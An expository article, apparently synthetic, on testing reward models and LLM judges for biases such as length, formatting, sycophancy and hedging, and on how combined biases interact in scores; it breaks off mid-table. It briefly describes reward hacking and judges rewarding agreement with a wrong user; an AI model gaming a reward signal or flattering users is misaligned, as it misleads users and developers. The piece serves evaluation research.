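# Interacting and compound failures in reward-model testing

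## How reward models are tested one failure at a time

A reward model gives a response a numerical score that estimates human preference. Developers use these scores to train language models or to choose among their outputs. The scores only approximate what people want, and researchers have documented that extra length, bullet points, agreement with the user, and a confident tone can raise them without making a response better. Researchers usually test for one such feature at a time.

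### What a reward model does

Reward models became common through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first train a base model, which only continues text, on questions with good answers until it responds like an assistant. Next they collect comparisons between pairs of responses and train a reward model, usually a copy of the first model, to predict which response people preferred. Finally, the assistant (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning) writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring text more likely.

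Best-of-N selection generates N candidate responses and returns the one with the highest score, with no further training of the policy. Both uses search for high-scoring responses, so if the reward model mistakenly favors a feature, responses with that feature tend to win. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the outcome, known as reward hacking, as high-scoring but low-quality output. Tests on a fixed set of responses are still informative about best-of-N selection. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports a correlation of 0.87 between a model's average score on the benchmark and its average best-of-N results on other tasks.

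Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability of preference. For responses A and B to the same prompt, with scores r(A) and r(B),

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives about 0.73 and a lead of two points about 0.88. Training adjusts the model so that these probabilities match the choices people made. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, only the gap between scores matters, so adding five points to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A score of 4.2 means little by itself, so testers look at the reward margin, which is the score of the better response minus the score of the worse one. A negative margin means the model ranked the pair wrongly.

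Many developers instead use an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to score or compare responses. A judge often only picks one of two responses, so there are no scores from which to compute a margin. The two kinds of model can also fail differently on the same test, so a result for one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

### The failure categories

A failure category is a named way a score can go wrong. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates most of the common categories with a single question, whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger.

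| Failure category | What goes wrong | Example of a response that scores too high |
|---|---|---|
| Length bias | Extra words raise the score without adding substance | "After detailed examination of the decimal values, 0.11 is greater than 0.9." |
| Formatting bias | Headings, bold type or lists raise the score | "**Analysis Summary:** After careful calculation: **0.11 > 0.9**" |
| Sycophancy | Agreement with the user raises the score | "You are absolutely correct." (to a user who believes 0.11 is larger) |
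| Overconfidence | A confident tone raises the score, or a hedge lowers it | "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9." |
| Missed factual error | The score does not fall, or falls too little, for a false statement | "The square root of 36 is 7." |

Zhou and colleagues distinguish biases from judgment errors. A reward model has a bias if it responds to length, formatting, agreement or tone, which are irrelevant to correctness. It makes a judgment error if it misses a factual error, such as a false square root, because it lacks knowledge or reasoning. The distinction is sensible, but their own examples show how hard it is to maintain, because every response in the table that illustrates a bias also gives or endorses a wrong answer.

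### The matched pair

To measure one category, testers build a matched pair of responses meant to differ in only one feature, so that the difference in scores measures that feature's effect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives examples for a question about the benefits of regular exercise. One base response is "Exercise benefits include better heart health, stronger bones, and improved mood." The edited version presents the same three benefits as a numbered list. A tester has the reward model score each version as a response to the question. Suppose the scores are 1.2 for the sentence and 1.9 for the list (invented figures). The list format then adds 0.7 points on this question, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts into a 67% preference for the list.

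A single pair of responses is weak evidence of a bias, so testers average the score difference over many pairs. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define the strength of a bias as this average, taken over prompts and over pairs that differ in a single attribute.

It is hard to edit a response so that only one feature changes. In the exercise example, the list version also changes "improved mood" to "mood elevation". The length example in the same paper is worse, because the response grows from ten words to 41 and also gains jargon such as "muscular fortification". Bharadwaj and colleagues reduce the problem by rewriting twice. A language model first adds the feature to the original response, then removes it from the result. They compare the two rewritten versions, and since both have passed through the rewriter, its stylistic effects should largely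 cancel. Wang and colleagues ask for minimal edits and use rewriters from three providers, reasoning that a bias that appears with all three probably comes from the attribute itself.

### Five features in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, structure (mainly list formatting), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used 100 queries for each feature, had GPT-4o write and edit the responses, and collected three human judgments on every pair. They ran four reward models, all trained on the same collection of preference data, and three LLM judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each feature, they report skew, the share of pairs in which the model favours the edited response, and miscalibration, the share in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's.

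The reward models favoured the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9%. They favoured structured responses in 89.5% of pairs, and people did so at roughly the same rate. Miscalibration was about 15% for structure but exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness. In the sycophancy comparisons, LLM judges chose the more agreeable version in about 75 to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. The reward models' overall rate was close to the human one, but they disagreed with the human majority on about 40% of individual pairs.

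The decimals in these figures overstate their precision. With about 100 pairs per feature, the 95% interval for the change in length skew after a round of corrective training ran from −29.7 to −0.7 points. In the appendix, the instruction for removing structure also repeats the one for removing sycophancy word for word. This may be a copying error, but if it is not, the structure pairs did not isolate structure.

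Skew measures the direction of a preference but not its size, which is a more basic limit for studying combined failures. A pair separated by 0.01 points counts as much as a pair separated by three. Researchers therefore cannot add the 60.1% skew for length to the 89.5% skew for structure to predict the score of a long, structured response. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on pooled examples of length, jargon and vagueness, but again measured each feature separately afterwards.

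### Five reward models in *One Bias After Another*

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested only reward models, five in total. Four were recent, three from the developer Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa, a smaller type of language model. Most of the tests used questions with known answers, which let the researchers check whether a bias changed a model's correct judgment to a wrong one.

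The length test used school mathematics problems and compared an incorrect solution (about 184 words on average) first with a concise correct one (about 171 words) and then with a verbose correct one (about 477 words). The overconfidence test added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before an answer. The sycophancy test changed the prompt so that the user suggested a wrong answer, then counted how often the reward model favored that answer. It included only questions that the model got right without the suggestion.

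| Reward model | Concise correct answer beats wrong one (%) | Verbose correct answer beats wrong one (%) | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | Agreement with a wrong user (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 9.4 | 63.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 22.6 | 58.3 |
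| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 27.1 | 30.8 |

A model indifferent to length would show the same accuracy in the first two columns. DeBERTa performs at chance on concise answers and reaches 83.7% on verbose ones, so its apparent skill at mathematics is a preference for length. The four newer models instead lose between 7.5 and 25 points when the correct answer is verbose. Fein and colleagues connect this to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for long responses. Such repairs can overcorrect, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes another risk, in which optimization pressure moves to a second biased feature. The verbose answers came from a single rewrite, so some of the loss may be due to other changes the rewriter made. Still, the direction of length bias evidently varies between models, so a tester who combines length with another feature cannot assume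 that length will raise the response's score.

Hedging lowered every model's accuracy, by 22.6 points on average. In a multiple-choice version of the mathematics problems, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a plainly stated wrong one only 26.5% of the time. In a second test of overconfidence, Fein and colleagues appended a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and checked whether the highest-scoring label correlated with the model's accuracy. The correlations ranged from almost zero for DeBERTa to 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B. They also found that scores depended on the correct option's position in a list and, weakly, on how closely a response resembled the style of particular language models.

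The hedging test nearly tests two features at once, since its four responses (correct, correct and hedged, wrong, wrong and hedged) cover every combination of correctness and hedging. However, the reported results are win rates, and some are close to 100%. On the multiple-choice mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the unhedged version higher in virtually every pair, whether the answer was right or wrong. Win rates that high can't show whether hedging lowered the score more in one case than in the other, but the underlying scores could.

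### One category per test, one figure per category

Other suites also test one failure at a time, but on a larger scale. For *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) assembled 28 transformations of an existing reward-model benchmark, including paraphrases, typos and stray quotation marks, that should not change which of two responses ranks higher. They ran ten reward models and recorded the drop in accuracy for each transformation. In one case, swapping the answer formats of the correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems reduced accuracy from above 95% to 73%. The most accurate of the seven models that produce scores lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations. The suite tests each transformation separately, so its results don't show how a model would handle a response with both typos and an unfamiliar answer format.

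Test suites for LLM judges also test one bias at a time. Zhou and colleagues sampled 500 instances for each of twelve bias types and ran trained reward models on them as well as LLM judges. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied only LLM judges of code and inserted twelve kinds of cue into the judge's prompt, one at a time. A distracting cue alone lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy on unit tests from 77.46% to 62.51%.

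When only one feature changes at a time, testers know what changed the score, and the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of categories. Testing every combination of five features, each present or absent, would mean covering 32 cases. However, a result for one category may not hold under other conditions. Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model, gave list formatting a clear bonus when users asked for how-to guides, but not on a broad mixture of prompts. The effect of formatting depended on the prompt even without a second flaw in the response.

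Some single-category tests also combine two features without separating their effects. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), a study of LLM judges, the formatting test pairs a wrong answer in professional formatting with a correct one in plain text. If the judge picks the wrong answer, it may have given formatting too much weight or failed to detect the error. Wang and colleagues' test of the reward model has a similar problem. They had responses about made-up events rewritten to include specific, subtly false details, and the average score rose by 2.52 points. The rewriting added detail and falsehood together, so the falsehood may have lowered the score by some unknown amount or not at all.

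Suppose a user insists that 0.11 is larger than 0.9. One response says plainly that 0.9 is larger. Another congratulates the user, works through the decimals under bold headings for 400 words and concludes that the user is right. Suppose also that tests on matched pairs show that, for some reward model, length adds 0.6 points, formatting adds 0.5, agreement adds 0.4 and a factual error subtracts 1.8 (these numbers are again invented). If the effects add up, the wrong response scores 0.3 points lower, so the model ranks the two correctly by a small margin. But each effect was measured with the other features held fixed. If an error subtracts only 1.2 points when the response agrees with the user, the wrong response finishes 0.3 ahead. If length and formatting together add 0.7 instead of 1.1, it finishes 0.7 behind. The four single-category results are the same in every case, so they can't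 show whether the effects in a real reward model add up when one response is long, well formatted, agreeable and wrong, or whether the joint effect differs from the sum (a statistical interaction) by enough to change the verdict.

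## What it means for two failures to interact

To find out whether two effects are additive, a tester needs four versions of the same response: one with neither feature, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with both. Single-category tests never produce the version with both. The reward model scores all four as responses to the same prompt, and the scores form a two-by-two table.

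### The interaction contrast

| | Without feature B | With feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Without feature A | $r_{00}$ | $r_{01}$ |
| With feature A | $r_{10}$ | $r_{11}$ |

The separate effect of A is $r_{10}-r_{00}$, the separate effect of B is $r_{01}-r_{00}$, and the joint effect is $r_{11}-r_{00}$. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate ones, which simplifies to a formula called the interaction contrast:

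$$I = r_{11}-r_{10}-r_{01}+r_{00}$$

If I is zero, the effects add up exactly. We can also write I as $(r_{11}-r_{01})-(r_{10}-r_{00})$, which is the effect of A when B is present minus the effect of A when B is absent. Swapping A and B gives the same number, so we can't tell from the four scores whether A changes how the model treats B or B changes how it treats A.

The contrast comes from factorial experiments, which vary several factors together. Definitions of the interaction differ in that field, so readers need to check which one each published figure uses before comparing them. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a review of medical trials that test two treatments at once, uses the same four cells but defines the interaction as half the difference between the two effects of A. In a regression, the interaction coefficient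 equals I if each feature is coded as 0 or 1, and a quarter of I if the codes are −1 and +1.

The contrast adds two scores and subtracts two, so adding a constant to every score leaves I unchanged, but doubling every score doubles I. An interaction of 0.3 may be large in one reward model and trivial in another, so a tester should report it alongside the separate effects or in standard deviations of the model's scores.

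### Amplification, saturation, masking and outweighing

The scores in the next four tables are invented. In the first, references to studies add 0.3 points to a plainly worded answer and technical wording adds 0.4, but the two together add 1.2.

| Amplification | Plain wording | Technical wording |
|---|---|---|
| No references | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| References | 1.3 | 2.2 |

The contrast is 2.2 − 1.3 − 1.4 + 1.0 = 0.5. This is amplification, meaning that the two features together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. This could happen if the model had learned to reward an academic style and treated each feature alone as weak evidence of that style.

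Saturation is the opposite case, in which each feature adds less when the other is present. Headings add 0.5 here and a list adds 0.6, but together they add only 0.8, so the contrast is −0.3.

| Saturation | No list | List |
|---|---|---|
| No headings | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Headings | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Saturation is easy to mistake for amplification when a tester removes features instead of adding them. Starting from the response with both features, deleting the headings lowers the score by 0.2 points, deleting the list lowers it by 0.3, and deleting both lowers it by 0.8, which is more than the sum of the single losses. Each single loss is small because the response keeps most of the bonus as long as one feature remains. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, measured headers and lists by deletion in a real reward model and found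 this pattern. The contrast is −0.3 whichever corner of the table the tester starts from, but readers need to know the starting corner to interpret "more than the sum".

Masking involves a flaw that should lower the score. In the next table, an error lowers the score of a plain response by 1.8 points and that of a formatted response by only 1.2.

| Masking | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.0 | 0.2 |
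| Formatted | 2.5 | 1.3 |

The contrast is +0.6. Amplification also gives a positive contrast, so to identify masking, a tester also needs to know that one of the separate effects is a penalty. The contrast does not show which factor changes the effect of the other. The table is equally consistent with a model that misses errors in formatted text and one that rewards formatting more when the content is wrong, adding 1.1 points to a wrong response and 0.5 to a correct one. Telling them apart would take evidence from outside the table.

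Despite the masking, this model still gets the important comparison right. The formatted wrong answer scores 1.3 and the plain correct answer 2.0. Compare a model with no interaction at all:

| Outweighing | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Formatted | 3.1 | 2.3 |

An error lowers the score by 0.8 points in both rows and formatting raises it by 1.1 in both columns, so the contrast is zero. Yet the formatted wrong answer scores 0.3 points higher than the plain correct one, because the formatting bonus is larger than the error penalty. This is normal for any model that adds up weighted features. *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (2026) proves that in a linear model of this kind, the difference between two scores is exactly the sum of each feature's contribution. In its example, one factor contributes 3 points in favor of an item and another contributes 2 against it,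 so the item wins by 1.

A tester who sees only that a formatted wrong answer has beaten a plain correct one can't tell masking from outweighing. To distinguish them, the tester can compare a correct and a wrong answer that are both formatted, then the same two answers without formatting. If the margin between correct and wrong is as large with formatting as without, the model penalizes the error in full, and the formatting bonus outweighs the penalty. A developer would then want to reduce the bonus or increase the penalty for errors in general. If the margin is smaller with formatting, the formatting is masking the error, and training on examples of errors in formatted responses would be a more direct remedy. Both can happen in one response, when formatting weakens the penalty and the bonus exceeds what remains.

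### The same scores as win rates

Many studies report win rates, or how often one response beats another. Converting reward scores to win rates can produce a strong interaction even when the scores have none. Suppose a bad response scores three points below its competitor, which gives it a win rate of 0.047 under the Bradley-Terry formula. Two features each add 1.5 points to its score, and together they add 3, so they don't interact in reward. Either feature alone raises the win rate to 0.182, and both together raise it to 0.500. The joint gain is 0.453, while the separate gains sum to 0.270.

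| Points behind at the start | Neither feature | One feature | Both features | Joint gain | Sum of separate gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.047 | 0.182 | 0.500 | 0.453 | 0.270 |
| 1.5 | 0.182 | 0.500 | 0.818 | 0.635 | 0.635 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.818 | 0.953 | 0.453 | 0.635 |

The features and the reward model are the same in every row, but a tester who started from weak responses would report amplification, one who started from an even match would report saturation, and one who started 1.5 points behind would report exactly additive effects. The results differ because the Bradley-Terry curve is S-shaped, steepest at a win rate of 0.5 and nearly flat near 0 and 1. Near 0.5, a small increase in score raises the win rate by about 0.25 per point. At 0.047 the rate is only about 0.045 per point, so the first feature adds little by itself but moves the response to a steeper part of the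 curve, where the second adds more.

Averaging over prompts makes this worse for win rates. If the effects on reward are additive on every prompt, they stay additive on average, because the average contrast in reward equals the contrast of the average scores. But with win rates, a test set that mixes close and lopsided pairs also mixes apparent saturation with apparent amplification, and the average depends on the proportion of each kind of pair.

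The S-curve is itself a modeling choice. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives it by assuming that each annotator judges the two responses with some personal bias and that the differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution. If the differences follow a normal distribution instead, the curve changes slightly. Converting the win rates in the first row of the table back into scores with the normal curve gives separate effects of about 0.76 each and a joint effect of 1.67, an amplification of roughly 0.14 that the Bradley-Terry scores don't contain. The discrepancy is small, but a tester who has only win rates couldn't tell which curve was right.

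### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, described this problem in psychology using a hypothetical memory experiment. People try to recall material after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions, and the proportion of correct answers falls more in the second condition. Whether forgetting is also faster there depends on how the quality of a memory relates to the chance of a correct answer. Loftus drew four possible curves for this relationship, all rising steadily. Under two of them, forgetting is faster in the second condition. Under the third, it is equally fast in both, and under the fourth, it is faster in the first.

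Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues give an everyday example, which they credit to Loftus, in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (2011). Over 100 km, driving at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, and driving at 70 instead of 60 saves about 14. Both changes add 10 km/h, so there is no interaction in speed but a large one in travel time.

An interaction is removable if some rescaling that preserves the order of all the scores makes it disappear. In a two-by-two table, this is possible whenever each feature moves the score in the same direction with and without the other. The masking table meets this condition. If the formatted wrong answer's score changes from 1.3 to 0.7 and the other three scores stay the same, the order of the four responses is unchanged, but formatting now adds 0.5 whether the answer is right or wrong, and the error lowers the score by 1.8 with or without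 formatting. An LLM judge that only ranks responses would order every pair the same way under both sets of scores, so rankings of these four responses could not reveal the masking.

No rescaling can remove a reversal of sign. Suppose a hedge lowers the score of a correct answer but raises the score of a wrong one (invented figures):

| Reversal | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.0 | 0.5 |
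| Hedged | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Any rescaling that keeps 2.0 above 1.5 and 0.8 above 0.5 leaves the hedge with a negative effect in one column and a positive effect in the other, whereas additive effects would have the same sign in both. Loftus calls this a crossover interaction and considers it the only interpretable kind when all a researcher knows about the curve is that it rises or is S-shaped. The table has to be checked along both its rows and its columns, because a clear reversal can appear down the columns even when there is none along the rows.

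An intermediate case is the table in which one feature has no effect at one level of the other, as when an error doesn't lower the score of a formatted response. Strictly speaking, rescaling can't remove this interaction either, since equal scores stay equal. But measurements can't establish that an effect is exactly zero, and if the error actually carried a tiny penalty, rescaling could remove the interaction. Wagenmakers and colleagues therefore call such cases "borderline nonremovable". They classified the 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of a psychology journal and found 42 borderline cases, 20 removable ones and only four crossovers, though they had to judge almost half of the 66 by eye.

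Testers who can only obtain rankings can also use three levels of each feature to check for double cancellation, a condition from measurement theory that Loftus describes. Let p, q and r be three lengths and a, b and c be three amounts of formatting. Suppose the model ranks the combination rb at least as high as qc, and qa at least as high as pb. If the features add up on some scale, then r + b ≥ q + c and q + a ≥ p + b. Adding the inequalities and cancelling b and q leaves r + a ≥ p + c, so the model must also rank ra at least as high as pc. If it doesn't, the features interact on every scale, even if neither feature's effect ever reverses direction. In Loftus's example of a failure, rb is 0.70 against 0.65 for qc, and qa is 0.45 against 0.35 for pb, but ra is 0.50 against 0.55 for pc.

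### Which scale to use for a reward model

Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, warn that a researcher who counted only reversals would overlook important interactions, and they recommend choosing a scale that suits the purpose of the study. Their example is a study of lung cancer. Compared with people exposed to neither hazard, smokers had 21.7 times the risk, people exposed to asbestos 10.2 times, and people exposed to both 43.1 times. If the excess risks add up, the joint figure should be 30.9. The observed figure is not significantly higher, so the data are compatible with no interaction on the additive scale. If the risks multiply, the joint figure should be 221.3. The observed figure is far lower, which is a strong negative interaction on the multiplicative scale. The purpose of the study was to find out whether workers exposed to asbestos needed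 special help to stop smoking. The additive scale is the relevant one because that question is about numbers of cases.

The choice is easier for reward models than for memory. Loftus grants that his warning is unnecessary when a researcher knows the exact curve, because the researcher can then convert the measurements back to the underlying quantity. Someone testing a reward model doesn't need to convert anything, since the model outputs the score directly.

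Whether the score is the right scale depends on how developers use it. Best-of-N selection needs only the order of the scores. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model need only match the true reward up to an order-preserving transformation. For selection, a removable interaction matters only if it changes which response ranks first.

In reinforcement learning the size of the score matters as well. Developers usually add a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the original policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* gives the policy that ideal training would reach under this penalty. The probability of each response is its original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Two reward models that rank every pair identically can therefore produce different policies. Applied to the four versions of a response, the formula implies

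$$\frac{\pi^*_{11}\,\pi^*_{00}}{\pi^*_{10}\,\pi^*_{01}} = \frac{\pi_{11}\,\pi_{00}}{\pi_{10}\,\pi_{01}}\; e^{I/\beta}$$

where π is the probability of a version before training and π* its probability afterwards. The ratio on the left measures how strongly the two features occur together. If the rewards have no interaction, training can make both features much more common but leaves this ratio where it was. With an interaction of 0.5 and β at 0.25, the ratio grows by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. So for training the contrast in reward has a definite meaning, even when some other scale would make it vanish.

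### Pass/fail results and recorded margins

Suppose a reward model scores a good response 3.0 and a worse one 2.0, a margin of 1.0. The model is biased towards length and formatting, each of which raises a score by 0.6 points, and the tester adds both to the worse response.

| Features added to the worse response | Its score | Reward margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.0 | Correct |
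| Length | 2.6 | 0.4 | Correct |
| Formatting | 2.6 | 0.4 | Correct |
| Length and formatting | 3.2 | −0.2 | Wrong |

The model passes both single tests and fails the combined one, although the two biases are additive. A combined failure after two single passes is therefore not evidence of an interaction, and it doesn't prove that testers need combined tests. Someone who recorded the margins would see that length and formatting each reduced the original margin of 1.0 by 0.6, and would predict a combined margin of −0.2 without building the fourth response. A pass/fail suite loses this information because it records margins of 1.0 and 0.4 as passes.

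In general, if the original margin is M and two features add a and b to the worse response, the margin with both is

$$M_{\text{both}} = M - a - b - I$$

Single tests that record margins measure every term on the right except I. Suppose each bias lowers the margin by only 0.3, so that the predicted margin is 0.4. If the features amplify each other by 0.5, the actual margin is −0.1. Both single tests pass and the predicted margin is positive, so only a test of the combination can find the failure. An interaction can also make the predicted margin lower than the actual margin. With two biases of 0.6 and a saturation of −0.3, adding the biases predicts a wrong verdict, but the actual margin is +0.1. An interaction changes the predicted verdict only if it moves the margin across zero, so combined tests are most useful where the predicted margin is close to zero.

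*VLTest* (2026), which tests vision-language models rather than reward models, uses this distinction in its definitions. It considers cases where a model answers correctly when only the image or only the text is changed but incorrectly when both are. It calls the failure additive if the sum of the two separate effects predicts a wrong answer, and an interaction failure if the sum still favors a correct one. The two biases of 0.6 would produce an additive failure, and the two biases of 0.3 with amplification would produce an interaction failure.

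Studies that record only verdicts can't make this separation. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) altered the images and questions given to models that answer questions about pictures. Of the questions that two Qwen models answered correctly under all 40 single alterations, they got 26 to 29% wrong under at least one combination. This is strong evidence that passing single tests does not guarantee passing combined ones. But Wan and Wang scored each answer only as right or wrong, so the result doesn't show how many of these failures were predictable from the single tests.

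Accuracy over a whole benchmark has the same weakness because it summarizes pass/fail results. Suppose again that a reward model has two additive biases of 0.6, both always favoring the worse response. If every pair has a margin of 1.0, either bias alone leaves accuracy at 100%, and both together reduce it to zero. If half the pairs have a margin of 0.5 and the other half 2.0, either bias alone reduces accuracy to 50%, and adding the second changes nothing. The biases appear to show extreme amplification on the first benchmark and complete saturation on the second, even though they don't interact in the reward model.

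Reports that a bias is worse on close comparisons are similarly ambiguous. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that LLM judges favor a response for its position in the prompt most strongly when the two candidates are of similar quality. The judge may give position more weight when the candidates are close. But a constant bonus for position would produce the same pattern, because it changes the verdict only when the other response's lead in quality is smaller than the bonus.

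The advantage of recorded margins grows with the number of features. Suppose five biases are worth 0.25 each and the quality margin is again 1.0. Any three biases leave a margin of 0.25, four produce a tie, and all five produce a wrong verdict. A pass/fail suite could run all ten pairs and all ten triples of features and find no failure, while a tester who records margins can predict the wrong verdict from five single-feature tests. A pass/fail suite can gain part of this advantage by requiring each of k features to use up less than 1/k of the original margin. If the effects are additive, no combination of features that pass can then overturn the verdict. In the example with two biases of 0.6, each uses more than half of the margin and would fail.

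These predictions have to be made separately for each pair. Suppose two pairs both start with a margin of 1.0. Length and formatting each reduce the margin by 0.9 in the first pair and by 0.3 in the second. Each effect averages 0.6, which predicts a margin of −0.2 and therefore a wrong verdict for both pairs, but the actual margins are −0.8 and +0.4. Published average biases are therefore a poor basis for predicting individual verdicts, even if the effects add exactly within each pair.

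Each edit must also make the same change when combined with the other as it does alone. A rewriter asked to add headings to a long response may add more headings than it would to a short one, or lengthen the text again. The fourth response, which has both edits, then contains extra material that affects the contrast. An apparent amplification of 0.3 might come from 80 additional words.

If an LLM judge only names a winner, the tester has no margins to record. If the tester can also see the probability the judge assigns to each verdict, the log odds can serve as a margin. However, adding effects on that scale assumes that the judge behaves like a Bradley-Terry model, which it was not trained to do. When the tester sees only the winner, combined tests are the direct way to find even additive failures.

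## Formatting and persuasion cues compared with the sum of their single effects

Two studies report both single and joint effects. In a reward model, headers and lists together had a smaller effect than the sum of their single effects, while in an LLM judge, pairs of persuasive sentences had a larger effect than the sum of theirs.

### Headers and lists in a reward model

*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, by Wang and colleagues, measures how formatting affects reward-model scores by deleting it. A rule-based program removed headers and bold type, list markers, or both from each response and changed nothing else. The reward model was small, built on a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and trained on 3,000 preference pairs. Across 18,537 responses that contained both kinds of formatting, deleting headers and bold type lowered the score by an average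 of 0.174 standard deviations, deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028, and deleting both lowered it by 0.485.

These three figures are enough to rebuild the two-by-two table. If the fully stripped response scores 0, the original scores 0.485, and the two partly stripped versions score 0.174 and 0.028 less than the original.

| | List markers deleted | List markers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold deleted | 0 | 0.311 |
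| Headers and bold kept | 0.457 | 0.485 |

Adding the two kinds of formatting to a stripped response raises the score by 0.457 and 0.311 separately, a sum of 0.768, but by only 0.485 together. The interaction contrast is 0.485 − 0.457 − 0.311 + 0 = −0.283, which is saturation. Removing each kind separately from the finished response lowers the score by 0.174 and 0.028, a sum of 0.202, while removing both lowers it by 0.485, or 2.4 times that sum.

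An audit that deletes one feature at a time would therefore find only 42% of formatting's total effect on this model's score. It would be furthest off on list markers, which add almost nothing when headers are present but add 0.311, about eleven times as much, when headers are absent. One standard deviation of this model's scores is about 2.16 raw points, so the total effect of 0.485 standard deviations corresponds to a 74% preference for the formatted version under the Bradley-Terry formula. An audit that only added single features to plain text would instead overestimate the total by 0.283.

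Wang and colleagues also scored the edited responses with two stronger reward models from Skywork and used the average of the two scores as their measure of true quality.

| Deleted | Drop in the small model's score | Drop in the stronger models' score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold | 0.174 | 0.313 | −0.139 |
| List markers | 0.028 | 0.044 | −0.016 |
| Both | 0.485 | 0.216 | +0.269 |

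The two single deletions suggest that formatting raises the small model's scores less than the stronger models' scores. The joint deletion shows that it raises them more, by 0.269 standard deviations. A developer testing for formatting bias with only single deletions would therefore get the direction of this difference wrong. In the stronger models, the interaction has the opposite sign, about +0.14, so headers and lists amplify each other. Whether two features saturate or amplify evidently depends on the reward model as well as the features.

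Wang and colleagues' joint deletion of all formatting is flawed because it also joins the lines of each list into one paragraph, which neither single deletion does. If joining the lines lowers the small model's score by some amount c, the interaction without it would be −0.283 + c. To account for the whole interaction, joining the lines would have to lower the score by more than removing every header and bold phrase does in a response that keeps its lists. That is possible, since a run-together list is hard to read. But the stronger models scored the same joined text 0.097 higher than the version that had lost only its headers, so a heavy penalty for joined lines would have to be specific to the small model. Scoring a version with joined lines and all its markup would measure c directly.

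The responses were also unusually heavy in formatting. They came from policies that had already trained for 600 steps against this reward model, and a typical response had about 16 headers or bold phrases and 15 list markers. The saturation might be much weaker in a response with one heading and three bullets.

### Do additive prices predict what a policy learns?

Wang and colleagues define a feature's price as the drop in score when it is deleted. They tested whether changes in prices predict what a policy learns, using four features: headers and bold, list markers, a closing summary, and a list of external resources. They trained eight altered copies of the reward model, each with a different combination of higher and lower prices. To change a feature's price, they trained the copy on pairs of a response and the same response without the feature. If the original model scored the full response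 Δ points higher, the copy's training label was the Bradley-Terry probability for a gap of Δ + δ, which raises the price by δ. They trained a ninth copy, the placebo, on unshifted labels. They then trained each of six partly trained policies against each of the nine models for 200 steps, making 54 runs. They fixed every forecast before the first run.

They compared two forecasts, both computed from responses that the policy wrote before the new training began. The price forecast assumes that each header, list marker and so on changes the reward by a fixed amount. The covariance forecast makes no such assumption. It scores every sampled response with the old and the new reward model, and checks whether responses with more of a feature gained more than other responses to the same prompt:

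$$\Delta s_k \approx \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f_k,\Delta r)\big]$$

Here $f_k$ is the amount of feature k in a response, $\Delta s_k$ is the change in its average amount after training, and $\Delta r$ is the change in a response's score. The covariance is taken over responses to a single prompt x, and κ reflects how far training moves the policy. If the edit changes only the fixed weights on a list of features, and $\Delta p_j$ is the change in feature j's weight, then $\Delta r=\sum_j \Delta p_j f_j$. The covariance becomes $\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_x(f_k,f_j)\,\Delta p_j$, which gives the weight-based forecast. The two forecasts can differ if the reward model does not add features up or if the edit changed the value of something not on the list.

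Both forecasts predicted the right direction in all 20 cases where the forecast had the same sign for all six starting policies. They differed in how much of the size of the change they explained at the end of training:

| Feature | Price forecast | Covariance forecast |
|---|---|---|
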